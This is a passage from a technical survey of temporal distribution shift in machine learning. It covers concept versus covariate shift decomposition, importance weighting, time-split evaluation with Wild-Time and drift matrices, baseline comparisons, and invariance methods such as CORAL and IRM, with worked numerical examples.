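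Using the new mix as the reference gives the more relevant quantity but a poor estimate of it. Only 20 of 1,000 past records come from B, so the standard error of B's old error rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 points, which is as large as the rise the analyst is trying to measure. If B never occurred in the past, there is no old relation to compare with the new one, and the method would attribute the whole rise to the inputs by construction. If the periods share no inputs, the decomposition is invalid, as Cai and colleagues state.

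A domain classifier that separates the periods almost perfectly is a sign of this problem. Sometimes the cause is trivial, such as a date or serial number among the inputs, which the analyst can remove. Otherwise, comparing periods closer together in time may help.

The choice of periods also affects the result. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that a drift alarm shows at best that the chosen sections of data look different, and that verifying whether the underlying concept has changed is often infeasible. If moving the boundary between the periods by a few months reverses the attribution, the analyst should not rely on it.

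### Which shifts occur in tabular data

The largest application of this decomposition is a study of tabular data, in which each record is a row of named variables. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used three datasets from the US census, on income, moving house and public health insurance, and two others, on traffic accidents and taxi rides. They compared 22 training methods in more than 86,000 configurations. To attribute the losses, they applied Cai and colleagues' decomposition to the best configuration of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table gives the seven settings they selected.

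| Task | Training data and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
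| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% |

Across 169 pairs of training and target data, the study reports that changes in P(Y|X) caused more than half of the loss in 87% of pairs, though its introduction gives the figure as 80%. It also gives 169 both as the number of possible pairs in the selected settings and as the number with a loss of more than 8 points, so it is unclear which pairs the percentages describe. On either figure, concept shift caused most of the loss in most pairs. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the reason, and Reddy and colleagues later reported evidence that hidden common causes are widespread in real tabular benchmarks. An expanded version of the study in 2025, with 172 pairs from eight datasets, again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most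 common, and that methods designed for robustness were no better than ordinary ones.

The main result is weak evidence about temporal generalisation, though, because almost all the pairs compare places. The one temporal setting has data from only four years, and it was the only natural setting in which changes in the inputs were prominent. New York in 2017 may have resembled New York in 2010 more than Puerto Rico resembles California. Neither this one setting nor the comparisons between states can establish whether input shift or concept shift usually dominates over time.

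Singh and colleagues re-examined the move from Nebraska to Louisiana with statistical tests that look for affected subgroups. They found harm from both kinds of shift, which agrees with the mixed attribution in the table. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana data, so an average can hide larger losses in part of the data. Their tests can also miss real changes. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each domain, the test detected a change in P(Y|X) confined to a subgroup in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for a standard kernel test.

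*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine newer models pretrained for tabular prediction, and all of them still got worse under distribution shift.

### Importance weighting when the inputs have changed

If only P(X) has changed, past records still show the right relation, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting, usually traced to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, corrects the proportions by giving each past record the weight

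w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and then minimising the weighted loss:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The past density p(x) cancels, so the weighted past loss estimates the loss under the new mix if P(Y|X) is the same in both periods. In the original two-group example, with B at 20% of past cases, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The weighted past error is 20%, while the true new error is 25%. The 5-point difference comes from the changed relation, which weights that depend only on the inputs can't account for. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, make the same point about a linear model in which a hidden variable affects both inputs and output. The best coefficients depend on the distribution of the hidden variable, and reweighting the inputs does not correct them.

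Weighting helps most when the model is too simple to fit every kind of input well. For example, a straight line can't fit a curved relation everywhere, but weighting makes it fit more closely for the inputs that will be common later. A model that can represent the true relation gains less from weighting. Reddy and colleagues cite a result that, if the model is correctly specified, ordinary maximum likelihood already achieves the best possible worst-case performance under covariate shift.

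The cost is higher variance, because a few records can come to dominate the estimate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 1,000 past records in the original example, n_eff is 640. If B made up only 2% of past cases, each B record would have a weight of 25, so 20 records would carry half the total weight and n_eff would fall to about 78. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance but leaves the mix partly uncorrected. Chen (2021), in *MANDOLINE*, notes that importance weighting also works poorly when the inputs have many dimensions. Weighting cannot help with inputs that never occurred in the past, so the analyst needs new labelled examples of them.

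A more basic obstacle in the temporal task is that q(x) describes inputs that do not exist yet. A bank that plans to open branches in a new region could forecast its future mix of applicants and weight past records to match that forecast. Without a forecast, it has to wait for the new applications.

### New labels and missing causes when the relation has changed

Adapting to a changed input-output relation requires new information about the outputs, and the decomposition can help decide where to collect it. Liu and colleagues trained one model on data from California and another on data from Puerto Rico, weighting both samples to match the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions and found the largest differences among college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled records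 from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican records.

Many occupations in this group also depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census as a possible missing cause. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable brought no significant improvement for the move from California to South Dakota. Recording a cause helps only if it accounts for the particular change, and Liu and colleagues needed labelled target data to check whether it did. For a future year, the best available substitute is to check whether the variable would have reduced the loss between past years.

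Sometimes the change is in how the data were recorded. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, trained at an academic hospital and moved to one that serves mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Their tests pointed to the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the input shift and the relation shift. The two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. Once the researchers corrected the difference, the input shift no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. A new software system can cause the same fault at a single hospital from one year to the next, so it is worth checking how each variable was recorded before modelling its change.

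### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose next year's inputs have arrived but the outcomes have not. In the two-group example, the analyst can see that B now makes up half of the cases. But the inputs have the same distribution whether the model errs on 30% of group B or 40%, and so does anything computed from them, including the model's predictions and its confidence. The analyst therefore can't use them to tell which error rate is correct.

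*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), on models that rank stocks, states as a theorem that if only P(Y|X) changes, no combination of scores computed from the inputs detects the change better than chance. In the tests of *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept shift left every label-free measure exactly unchanged, necessarily so because the inputs stayed the same. When P(X) changes as well, an alarm based on inputs can go off, but it doesn't show whether P(Y|X) has changed.

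The inputs give information about the input-output relation only under an assumption that links the two, such as label shift, where P(X|Y) stays fixed. In the earlier flu example, fever with a cough occurs in 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others. If 38% of this week's patients have these symptoms, the share π with flu satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.38, so π is 40%. The analyst can then calculate the new P(Y|X) without diagnosing any of this week's patients. But if another virus with the same symptoms is spreading, P(X|Y) has changed and the answer is wrong, and the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the symptom counts.

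General bounds on future error contain the same gap. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, start from a bound of this form:

new error ≤ past error + disagreement term + λ

The disagreement term compares how often two classifiers disagree in each period, which requires no labels. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the single classifier that best fits both periods, and computing it requires labels from the new period. If the input-output relation has changed a great deal, no single classifier fits both periods well, so λ is large.

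Detecting a change in the input-output relation requires labels, but a modest number can be enough. With 100 labelled new cases from group B, the standard error of an error rate near 40% is about 5 percentage points. If the old rate of 30% is well established, that is precise enough to detect a 10-point rise with reasonable confidence.

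## Splitting data by time and setting the baselines

To find out how a model will perform on future data, an analyst has to train it on earlier periods and test it on later ones. The usual practice in machine learning is to hold out a random share of the records, which puts examples from every period in both the training and test sets. The model then learns about the test periods during training, which it can't do for future periods in real use.

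With the boundary that turns 18 degrees each period, a random split can favour the model that does worse on the next period. Suppose the analyst holds out a random tenth of the data from the five past periods. The pooled boundary, at 36 degrees, misclassifies 20%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 20% of the held-out inputs in those periods, or 12% on average. The last-domain boundary, at 72 degrees, misclassifies 20% on average, so the random split favours the pooled model. But if the next angle is 90 degrees, the pooled model misclassifies 30% of inputs and the last-domain model 10%.

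Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran a related comparison on real data in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark with five dated datasets and six prediction tasks. They trained one model on data up to a split date and another on data from all periods, then tested both on the later periods. On news headlines, the first model's accuracy was 70.4% and the second's was 78.1%. On research paper titles, the figures were 45.9% and 52.1%. The test set contained every example from the later periods, so the mixed training data may have included some of the test examples, which would exaggerate the gap. Yao and colleagues describe large gaps on all tasks, but for hospital readmissions the model trained on all periods was less accurate, at 57.2% against 61.3% for the other model.

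Information can leak between training and test data even when they are split by date. If one record of a building falls before the split date and another falls after it, the model may recognise the building. Wild-Time's satellite dataset prevents this by starting from splits whose images come from separate locations. Choices about which data to include can also depend on the future. Wild-Time's headline dataset keeps only the 11 of 41 categories that appear in every year from 2012 to 2018, which an analyst in 2015 could not have identified.

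### Fixed splits, moving splits and the drift matrix

Wild-Time has two ways of testing. Eval-Fix uses a single split date. The model trains on everything before it, and R_t is its score in each later period t. With T_test as the set of later periods, the two summary measures are

Avg = (1/|T_test|) Σ_{t∈T_test} R_t
Worst = min_{t∈T_test} R_t

Every period counts equally in the average, however many examples it has. The worst-period score reveals a bad year that the average would hide.

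Eval-Stream moves the split date forward one period at a time, updates the model, and tests it on the next K periods. If R_ij is the score in period j of the model trained up to period i, and N is the number of starting periods, then

Avg_stream = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_ij
Worst_stream = (1/N) Σ_i min_{i<j≤i+K} R_ij

Yao and colleagues set K to ten years for yearbook photos, six for satellite images and paper titles, and three for headlines. Eval-Fix takes less compute and suits a model that will be used for a long time without updates. Eval-Stream suits a model that is updated regularly, and its results depend less on any single date.

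Each entry M_ij of a drift matrix is the score of a model trained on all data up to period i and tested on period j. For i ≥ j, the test uses held-out examples from a period that the model trained on. The table gives ERM's accuracy in the turning example, as a percentage. After an even number of periods, a range of boundaries fits the pooled data equally well, and the table uses the middle of that range.

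| Trained up to | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Period 2 | 95 | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| Period 3 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Period 4 | 85 | 95 | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| Period 5 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 80 |

Eval-Fix with a split after period 3 uses only the entries 80 and 70, so the average is 75% and the worst is 70%. Eval-Stream with K = 2 uses two entries from each of the first three rows, which gives an average of 80% and a mean worst score of 75%. The two evaluations therefore give different scores for the same data and training method.

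*Drift Happens* summarises the whole matrix with three numbers:

In-distribution score = mean of M_ii
Future score = mean of M_ij over all j > i
Decay = in-distribution score − future score

For measures where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed. In the table, ERM scores 90% in distribution and 75% on future periods, a decay of 15 points. The last-domain baseline would score 100% in distribution and 80% on future periods, a decay of 20 points. It decays more than ERM but is more accurate on future data. Decay measures how far an in-distribution score overstates future performance, while the future score is the one to use for choosing a model.

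### Choosing settings without using the future

The analyst needs validation data to choose training settings such as the learning rate. Yao and colleagues held out 10% of the examples from each training period (20% for the hospital data) and chose the settings that did best on those. This uses no future data, but it has the same weakness as a random split, because it favours settings that suit the training years.

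It is usually better to hold back the latest training period, as in the earlier check of a forecasting rule. In the turning example, the pooled boundary then has an error of 20% to 30% on the fifth period, compared with 10% for the last-domain boundary. The analyst therefore chooses last-domain training and retrains on the fifth period, so that the final model learns from the newest labels.

The time gap between training and validation data should match the gap between training data and real use. If a bank needs two years to find out whether a loan defaults, its newest labelled loans are two years old when the model goes into service. The validation loans should therefore be issued at least two years after the training loans.

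This approach needs enough training periods to run more than once. Wild-Time's hospital data have only two, each covering three years, so the analyst could train on one and validate on the other but couldn't repeat the trial to check whether the result was typical. With a longer history, the analyst can repeat the procedure at several cutoffs and average the results.

Choosing settings on the test periods invalidates the result for two reasons. First, the best score is partly luck. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and their test scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of them will score about 83.7% on average. Second, the choice can use information that a forecast wouldn't have. Suppose a method has a setting for the direction in which the boundary turns next. An analyst who chooses the direction after seeing the sixth period's labels will report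 zero error whether the boundary went on to 90 degrees or turned back to 54, although a real forecast could be right in only one of those cases. The same objection applies to using future scores to choose when to stop training or which random seed to report.

### The three baselines

A score on later data is hard to interpret without knowing what simpler training would have achieved. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, compared their method with three baselines that any new method should have to beat:

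- **ERM** has the most data, but gives outdated examples as much weight as recent ones.
- **Last-domain** trains only on the most recent period. Its data are the most up to date, but there may be too few of them.
- **Incremental fine-tuning** trains on the first period and then continues on each later one in turn, at a lower learning rate. The model ends on the newest data while keeping some of what it learned before.

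None of the three baselines is always the strongest. In Cai, Bai and colleagues' experiments, ERM was the best of the three, or tied for best, on all six datasets. On rotated digits, its error was 6.6%, compared with 74.2% for last-domain and 57.1% for incremental fine-tuning. The digits had rotated through more than a full turn during training, so the pooled data already contained the test orientations. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* uses a stricter test, in which two moon-shaped groups of points rotate through a single turn and the model doesn't see the last quarter during training. On that test, the smallest network had an error of 12.7% with last-domain and 18.5% with ERM.

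The strongest baseline also varies across real datasets. In Wild-Time, incremental fine-tuning was 4.4 points more accurate than ERM on paper titles but 9.8 points less accurate on satellite images. A paper that reports only one baseline may therefore omit the strongest. Each baseline should also have the same network, training data and tuning effort as the new method, and the comparison should cover several random seeds.

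### How much accuracy ERM lost in Wild-Time

The table gives Yao and colleagues' 2022 results for ERM under Eval-Fix. The scores are percentages of correct predictions, except for hospital deaths, which use AUC. AUC is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived.

| Task | Training period | Test period | In-distribution | Later periods | Loss (points) |
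|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook: gender from a school photo | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99 | 79.50 | 18.49 |
| FMoW-Time: land use from a satellite image | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07 | 54.07 | 4.00 |
| MIMIC-IV: readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00 | 61.33 | 11.67 |
| MIMIC-IV: death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89 | 72.89 | 18.00 |
| HuffPost: news category from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40 | 70.42 | 8.98 |
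| arXiv: subject category from a paper title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78 | 45.94 | 7.84 |

The mean loss is about 11.5 points, or about 15% when each loss is measured as a share of the in-distribution score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which no single task reaches on either measure. Some of the losses are also uncertain. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the later score was 6.2 points on Yearbook and 9.0 for hospital deaths, so a new method's advantage of two or three points on these tasks could easily be chance.

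These losses are not estimates of how quickly models usually go out of date, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop. For each dataset, they tried split dates that put between 40% and 80% of the timeline in training, and kept the date at which ERM's performance dropped the most. This makes the benchmark demanding, but it may put ERM at a slight disadvantage against methods whose results weren't used to choose the date. Even so, none of the thirteen methods they tested was consistently more robust than ERM.

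The published split dates are also inconsistent. The main text puts satellite images up to 2015 in the training data, but the example counts in the appendix match a split after 2012, which is the split used in the table above. For Yearbook, the appendix totals include 828 photos, apparently those from 1970, on both sides of the split. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should therefore report the exact years.

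### How decay differs between types of network

*Drift Happens*, published in July 2026, used drift matrices to examine whether some kinds of neural network age more slowly than others. It covers three datasets:

| Dataset | Periods | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, 1905–2013 | 104 years | Gender from a photo | Accuracy |
| Amazon Reviews, 2014–2023 | 20 half-years | Star rating from a review | Squared error, with each rating counting equally |
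| arXiv, 2000–2025 | 26 years | Seven subject categories from title and abstract | AUC, averaged over the categories |

Each period contributes 70% of its examples to training and 30% to in-distribution testing. The researchers trained every model for a fixed number of passes over the data and used the final version, so scores on future data did not affect when training stopped. They averaged the results over five seeds for Yearbook and three for the text datasets.

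For Yearbook, the study trained four families of network in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the image as a plain list of pixels. A convolutional network (CNN) looks for local patterns wherever they occur, and a ResNet is a deeper version with shortcut connections. A vision transformer (ViT) learns which patches of the image to relate to one another. The study also tested nine pretrained encoders, which turn an image into features, by freezing them and training only a final layer. The table shows a selection of these models. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the last column gives the share of each model's accuracy above 50% that it lost on future years.

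| Model | Parameters | In-distribution (%) | Future (%) | Decay (points) | Share of accuracy above 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, large | 2.1 million | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| ResNet, large | 2.1 million | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP, large | 2.1 million | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| ViT, large | 2.2 million | 68.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 44% |
| CNN, small | 94,000 | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 33% |
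| ResNet, small | 98,000 | 87.3 | 75.0 | 12.3 | 33% |
| MLP, small | 98,000 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| ViT, small | 75,000 | 74.2 | 64.6 | 9.6 | 40% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 21.6 million | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

The CNNs and ResNets lost the most points. The study attributes this to their learning small details that separate the classes very well in the training years but lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the large CNN's predictions depended more narrowly on the area around the eyes, while the MLP's still depended on the whole image. This fits the explanation, but the study did not test whether those details caused the decay.

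The large CNN was nevertheless the most accurate of all 21 models on Yearbook, both in distribution and on future years. Choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy alone, which the study advises against, would therefore have selected the best model for future years. The steadier models mostly had less accuracy to lose, and relative to guessing, the small MLP and the frozen DINOv3-S lost more than the CNNs did.

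How the decay measure averages accuracies also affects the result. Each training cutoff contributes one entry to the in-distribution score, but early cutoffs contribute more entries to the future score because more periods follow them. On Yearbook, about three quarters of the future entries come from models trained on the first half of the timeline, which had the least data. Suppose a dataset has three periods, and models trained up to periods 1, 2 and 3 have accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% in every period. No model's accuracy falls over time, but the in-distribution score is 76.7% and the future score is 66.7%, a decay of 10 points.

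Computing decay separately for each cutoff avoids this problem, and it changes the ranking. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the vision transformers 20.3, compared with 16.7 for the CNNs, 16.2 for the ResNets and 12.4 for the MLPs. Among models trained up to 1978, every family was more accurate on later years than on 1978 itself. Yearbook photos from around 1980 seem harder than those from the 1990s, as Yao and colleagues' results also suggest. Comparing M_ij with M_jj, the score of a model trained up to the test period, would help separate the effect of a model's age from the difficulty of the test year.

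The study acknowledges that model size is a further confound. The small MLP, CNN and ResNet each decayed less than their larger versions, and the low decay of MLPs appeared mostly in the small one. At about 2.1 million parameters, the MLP decayed only 1.5 points less than the CNN.

On Amazon Reviews, the trained models all received the same frozen text features. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, had among the lowest in-distribution errors but decayed the most, by 0.106 to 0.128. Simple networks that average the features of all the words decayed by 0.075 to 0.089. According to the study, the ranking reverses far enough into the future. This happened for models trained only on the first half of 2014, with an average future error of 1.10 for the recurrent networks and 0.99 for the simple ones. Averaged over all cutoffs, the recurrent networks were still slightly more accurate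 on future reviews.

arXiv is the exception to the pattern. All the families trained on the shared features reached an in-distribution AUC of roughly 97% to 98% and lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points. The study's explanation is that the pretrained features already identify a paper's topic, so the choice of network on top of them matters little. The encoder that produced these features, RoBERTa, dates from 2019. Models trained on papers up to 2000 therefore had indirect access to later language, and this part of the test is not a strict forecast. Among the other frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 had the lowest decay of any model on Amazon Reviews but lost 6.5 points on arXiv, more than every model except ELECTRA. How quickly an encoder ages thus depends on the task.

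### Why Yearbook scores from different papers are not comparable

Many papers on temporal generalisation report a Yearbook score, but the scores can't all be ranked together because the set-ups differ. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) took its set-up from earlier work by Xie and colleagues, while the other papers used different years or networks. The table compares only the error of ordinary training.

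| Source | Split and period length | Network | ERM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Up to 1970, then 1971–2013; one year | Small CNN | 20.5% |
| Cai, Bai and colleagues | 40 randomly chosen years, last 30% for testing; one year | Small CNN | 8.6% |
| Liu, Miller and colleagues | Set-up of Xie and colleagues | As in that set-up | 11.5% |
| *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* | 1930–1969, then 1970–2013; two years | Pretrained DINOv2, two sizes | 13.8% and 12.5% |

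Every row nominally uses the same training method, but the error ranges from 8.6% to 20.5%. Changing the split date alone can produce a difference this large. In *Drift Happens*, the large CNN's error on all later years was 19.8% when the training data ended in 1944, 8.6% when it ended in 1978 and 1.8% when it ended in 2012, which left only one year to predict. The error also depends on the network. With the 1978 cutoff, the 21 models had errors between 8.6% and 40.1%.

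Longer periods can raise a model's worst-period score by averaging bad years with good ones. If a model scores 60% in one year and 80% in the next, its worst-period score is 60% when each year is a separate period. If the two years have the same number of photos and form a single period, the score is 70%. Longer periods also give the last-domain baseline more training data.

Even the order of the baselines changes between papers. In Cai, Bai and colleagues' tests, ERM had a lower error than incremental fine-tuning, at 8.6% against 11.0%. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, fine-tuning did better than ERM with both network sizes, with errors of 11.7% and 10.9%. That paper's own method had an error of 9.3% with the smaller network and clearly outperformed ERM on the same split, but a ranking across papers would put it behind Cai, Bai and colleagues' ERM. To compare two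 methods on Yearbook, researchers have to run both on the same years, with the same period length and network.

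## Training for features whose meaning stays the same

A model can avoid relying on a changing relation by leaving out the features involved. If some features have predicted the output in the same way in every past period, a predictor that uses only those features works without forecasting any change, as long as those relations hold. It loses any predictive information the other features would have added. Most methods of this kind come from general domain generalisation, and researchers later applied them to periods of time.

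The methods treat a network as a predictor w∘Φ, where Φ turns an input x into features Φ(x) and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. R_e(f) is the average loss of a predictor f in domain e.

### Three training objectives

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty when the features are distributed differently in different domains. Up to scaling, its objective is

minimise over Φ, w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) + λ Σ_{e<e'} (‖μ_e − μ_e'‖² + ‖C_e − C_e'‖²)

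Here μ_e is the average of the features in domain e, and C_e is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The second sum runs over all pairs of domains, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL addresses covariate shift by making the distribution of the classifier's input features similar in every domain. The penalty contains no labels, so a change in the relation between features and labels does not affect it.

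Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, aimed at concept shift. Their method, IRM, looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training domain:

minimise over Φ, w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)
subject to: R_e(w∘Φ) ≤ R_e(v∘Φ) for every classifier v and every domain e

With squared loss or log loss, the condition means that the average output for a given feature value, E[Y|Φ(X)], is the same in every domain where that value occurs. Each constraint is itself a training problem, which makes the objective hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the whole prediction and fixes the classifier at the number w = 1:

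minimise over Φ: Σ_e R_e(Φ) + λ Σ_e [dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]²

The derivative is zero when making all the predictions slightly stronger or slightly weaker would not reduce the loss in that domain.

Worst-group training, or GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss in the domain where the predictor does worst:

minimise over f: max_e [R_e(f) − r_e]

The optional baseline r_e stops an unusually noisy domain from dominating the maximum. When the baselines are zero, the worst loss is an upper limit on the loss for any mixture of the training domains. GroupDRO therefore protects against a future that combines past conditions in new proportions, but not against conditions outside that range. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, GroupDRO's solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training losses, so it resembles ERM with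 some domains counted more heavily.

### The coloured-digits example

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits with a misleading colour. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agreed with its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

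In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the task to two binary inputs, shape and colour, for which the objectives can be worked out by hand. Let shape, colour and label each be +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best prediction from shape alone is ±0.5 in both domains, but from colour alone it is ±0.6 in the first (0.8 − 0.2) and ±0.8 in the second. A compromise of ±0.7 for colour is therefore too strong in the first domain and too weak in the second.

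| Predictor | Loss, first domain | Loss, second domain | Derivatives at w = 1 | Sum of squared derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ±0.7 | 0.325 | 0.185 | +0.07 and −0.07 | 0.0098 |
| Shape, ±0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the colour predictor's total loss is 0.24 lower than the shape predictor's. The penalty adds 0.0098λ to the colour predictor's loss and nothing to the shape predictor's, so the shape predictor has the lower penalised loss once λ exceeds about 25. GroupDRO still selects the colour predictor, because colour is the better cue even in the worse of the two training domains.

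With real images and a neural network, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0% in the test domain.

The example favours IRM because the colour cue reverses. In the two-input version, ERM follows colour whenever shape and colour conflict, so its accuracy equals the rate at which colour and label agree. If that rate were 85% in the next domain, ERM would be right 85% of the time and the shape predictor 75%. Discarding colour improves accuracy only if that rate falls below 75%. An unstable cue can therefore still be worth using, and past instability alone does not show how far its agreement with the label will fall.

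### Periods of time as domains

To apply these methods to dated records, an analyst must first define the domains. Yao and colleagues slid a window of L consecutive periods along the training data and treated the periods in each window as one domain, which gives T − L + 1 domains from T periods. With seven periods and L = 3, the domains are periods 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. They named the adapted methods CORAL-T, IRM-T and GroupDRO-T.

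Because the windows overlap, periods 3, 4 and 5 each appear in three windows, but period 7 appears in only one. Yao and colleagues sample equally from every window, so if the periods are the same size, period 7, the newest, supplies 1/15 of the training examples instead of 1/7. Those examples may be the most useful ones for a model meant for period 8.

Overlapping windows also blur the change that the methods are supposed to detect. In the example where the boundary turns 18 degrees each period, it turns 72 degrees between the first and last of the five training periods. With three-period windows, it turns only 36 degrees between the middle period of the first window and that of the last.

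In Yao and colleagues' tests, overlapping windows usually gave better results than separate ones. On yearbook photos, IRM-T reached 80.5% with overlapping windows and 77.2% with separate ones. On satellite images, however, it did worse with overlapping windows (45.0%) than with separate ones (49.7%).

Continuous invariance learning avoids the choice of windows by using each example's exact date t. Its starting point is that a stable relation between features and label makes the label uninformative about the date once the features are known. A penalty can therefore compare two ways of predicting the date:

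penalty = min over h: E[(t − h(Φ(x)))²] − min over g: E[(t − g(Φ(x), y))²]

The function h predicts the date from the features alone, and g also receives the label. If the label improves the prediction, the relation between features and label has changed. Suppose the two coloured training domains were two years with equally many images. Given only its colour, an image has a 50% chance of coming from the second year. If its label does not match its colour, the chance falls to 0.1/0.3 = 33%, because mismatches are rarer in the second year. If shape is used instead of colour, the chance stays at 50%.

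This pools information from all dates, which helps when each date has few examples. But a penalty based on squared error detects only changes that alter the average date, so it can miss periodic change. For example, if colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first and last of three equal years and 80% in the middle one, the label would not change the average date, and the penalty would be zero.

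### When alignment removes useful information

Aligning features can discard a stable cause of the output. If applicants' incomes rise over the years but the default rate at each income stays the same, an invariant predictor should use income. But CORAL penalises income because its average has changed. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection with a simulated cause whose variance differs between domains.

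A change in class frequencies makes the problem worse. In the earlier flu example, 5% of patients have flu in summer and 40% in winter. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both seasons, any classifier built on them diagnoses flu in the same share q of patients in each. Its error rate in a season is at least the gap between q and the true share, so

summer error + winter error ≥ |q − 0.05| + |0.40 − q| ≥ 0.35

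The average error of an exactly aligned predictor is therefore at least 17.5%. A rule that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has fever with a cough is wrong for 10.5% of patients in summer and 14% in winter, or 12.25% on average. An exactly aligned predictor cannot use this symptom because it is more common in winter. CORAL matches only averages and covariances, and only to the degree set by λ, so the harm may be smaller in practice.

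One remedy is to align the features separately within each class by matching P(Φ(X)|Y). This suits label shift. Arjovsky and colleagues note that it could also solve the coloured-digits task but fails if the mix of digits within a class changes.

Dong and colleagues argue for aligning both the inputs and their relation to the labels, and conclude that neither kind of alignment is enough by itself. They apply the earlier decomposition of distribution shift to the learned features R = Φ(X), so that I(R;D) measures the covariate shift that remains in the features and I(Y;D|R) measures the concept shift. Their method, inter-domain distribution matching (IDM), aligns both the features and the gradients across domains, where the gradients are the directions in which each domain's examples would change the network's parameters. When the gradients have the same distribution in every domain, an update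 depends little on which domain the data came from, which discourages the network from learning relations that hold in only one domain.

Their analysis does not remove the flu problem. For a classifier with average loss L over all domains and loss L_t on the test domains, they prove that

P(L_t − L ≥ ε) ≤ (M / (ε√2)) √I(R;D) + 2L*/ε

where M is the largest possible loss and L* is the lowest average loss that any classifier can achieve from the features R. Alignment makes the first term small. In the flu example, though, exact alignment leaves features with an L* of at least 0.175, and the bound then provides no information about any gap ε below 0.35. Dong and colleagues interpret L* as the level of label noise, but it also rises when alignment removes useful information. They report that IDM outperformed various baselines on coloured digits and on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets,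 but those domains are not successive periods.

### When IRM keeps an unstable feature

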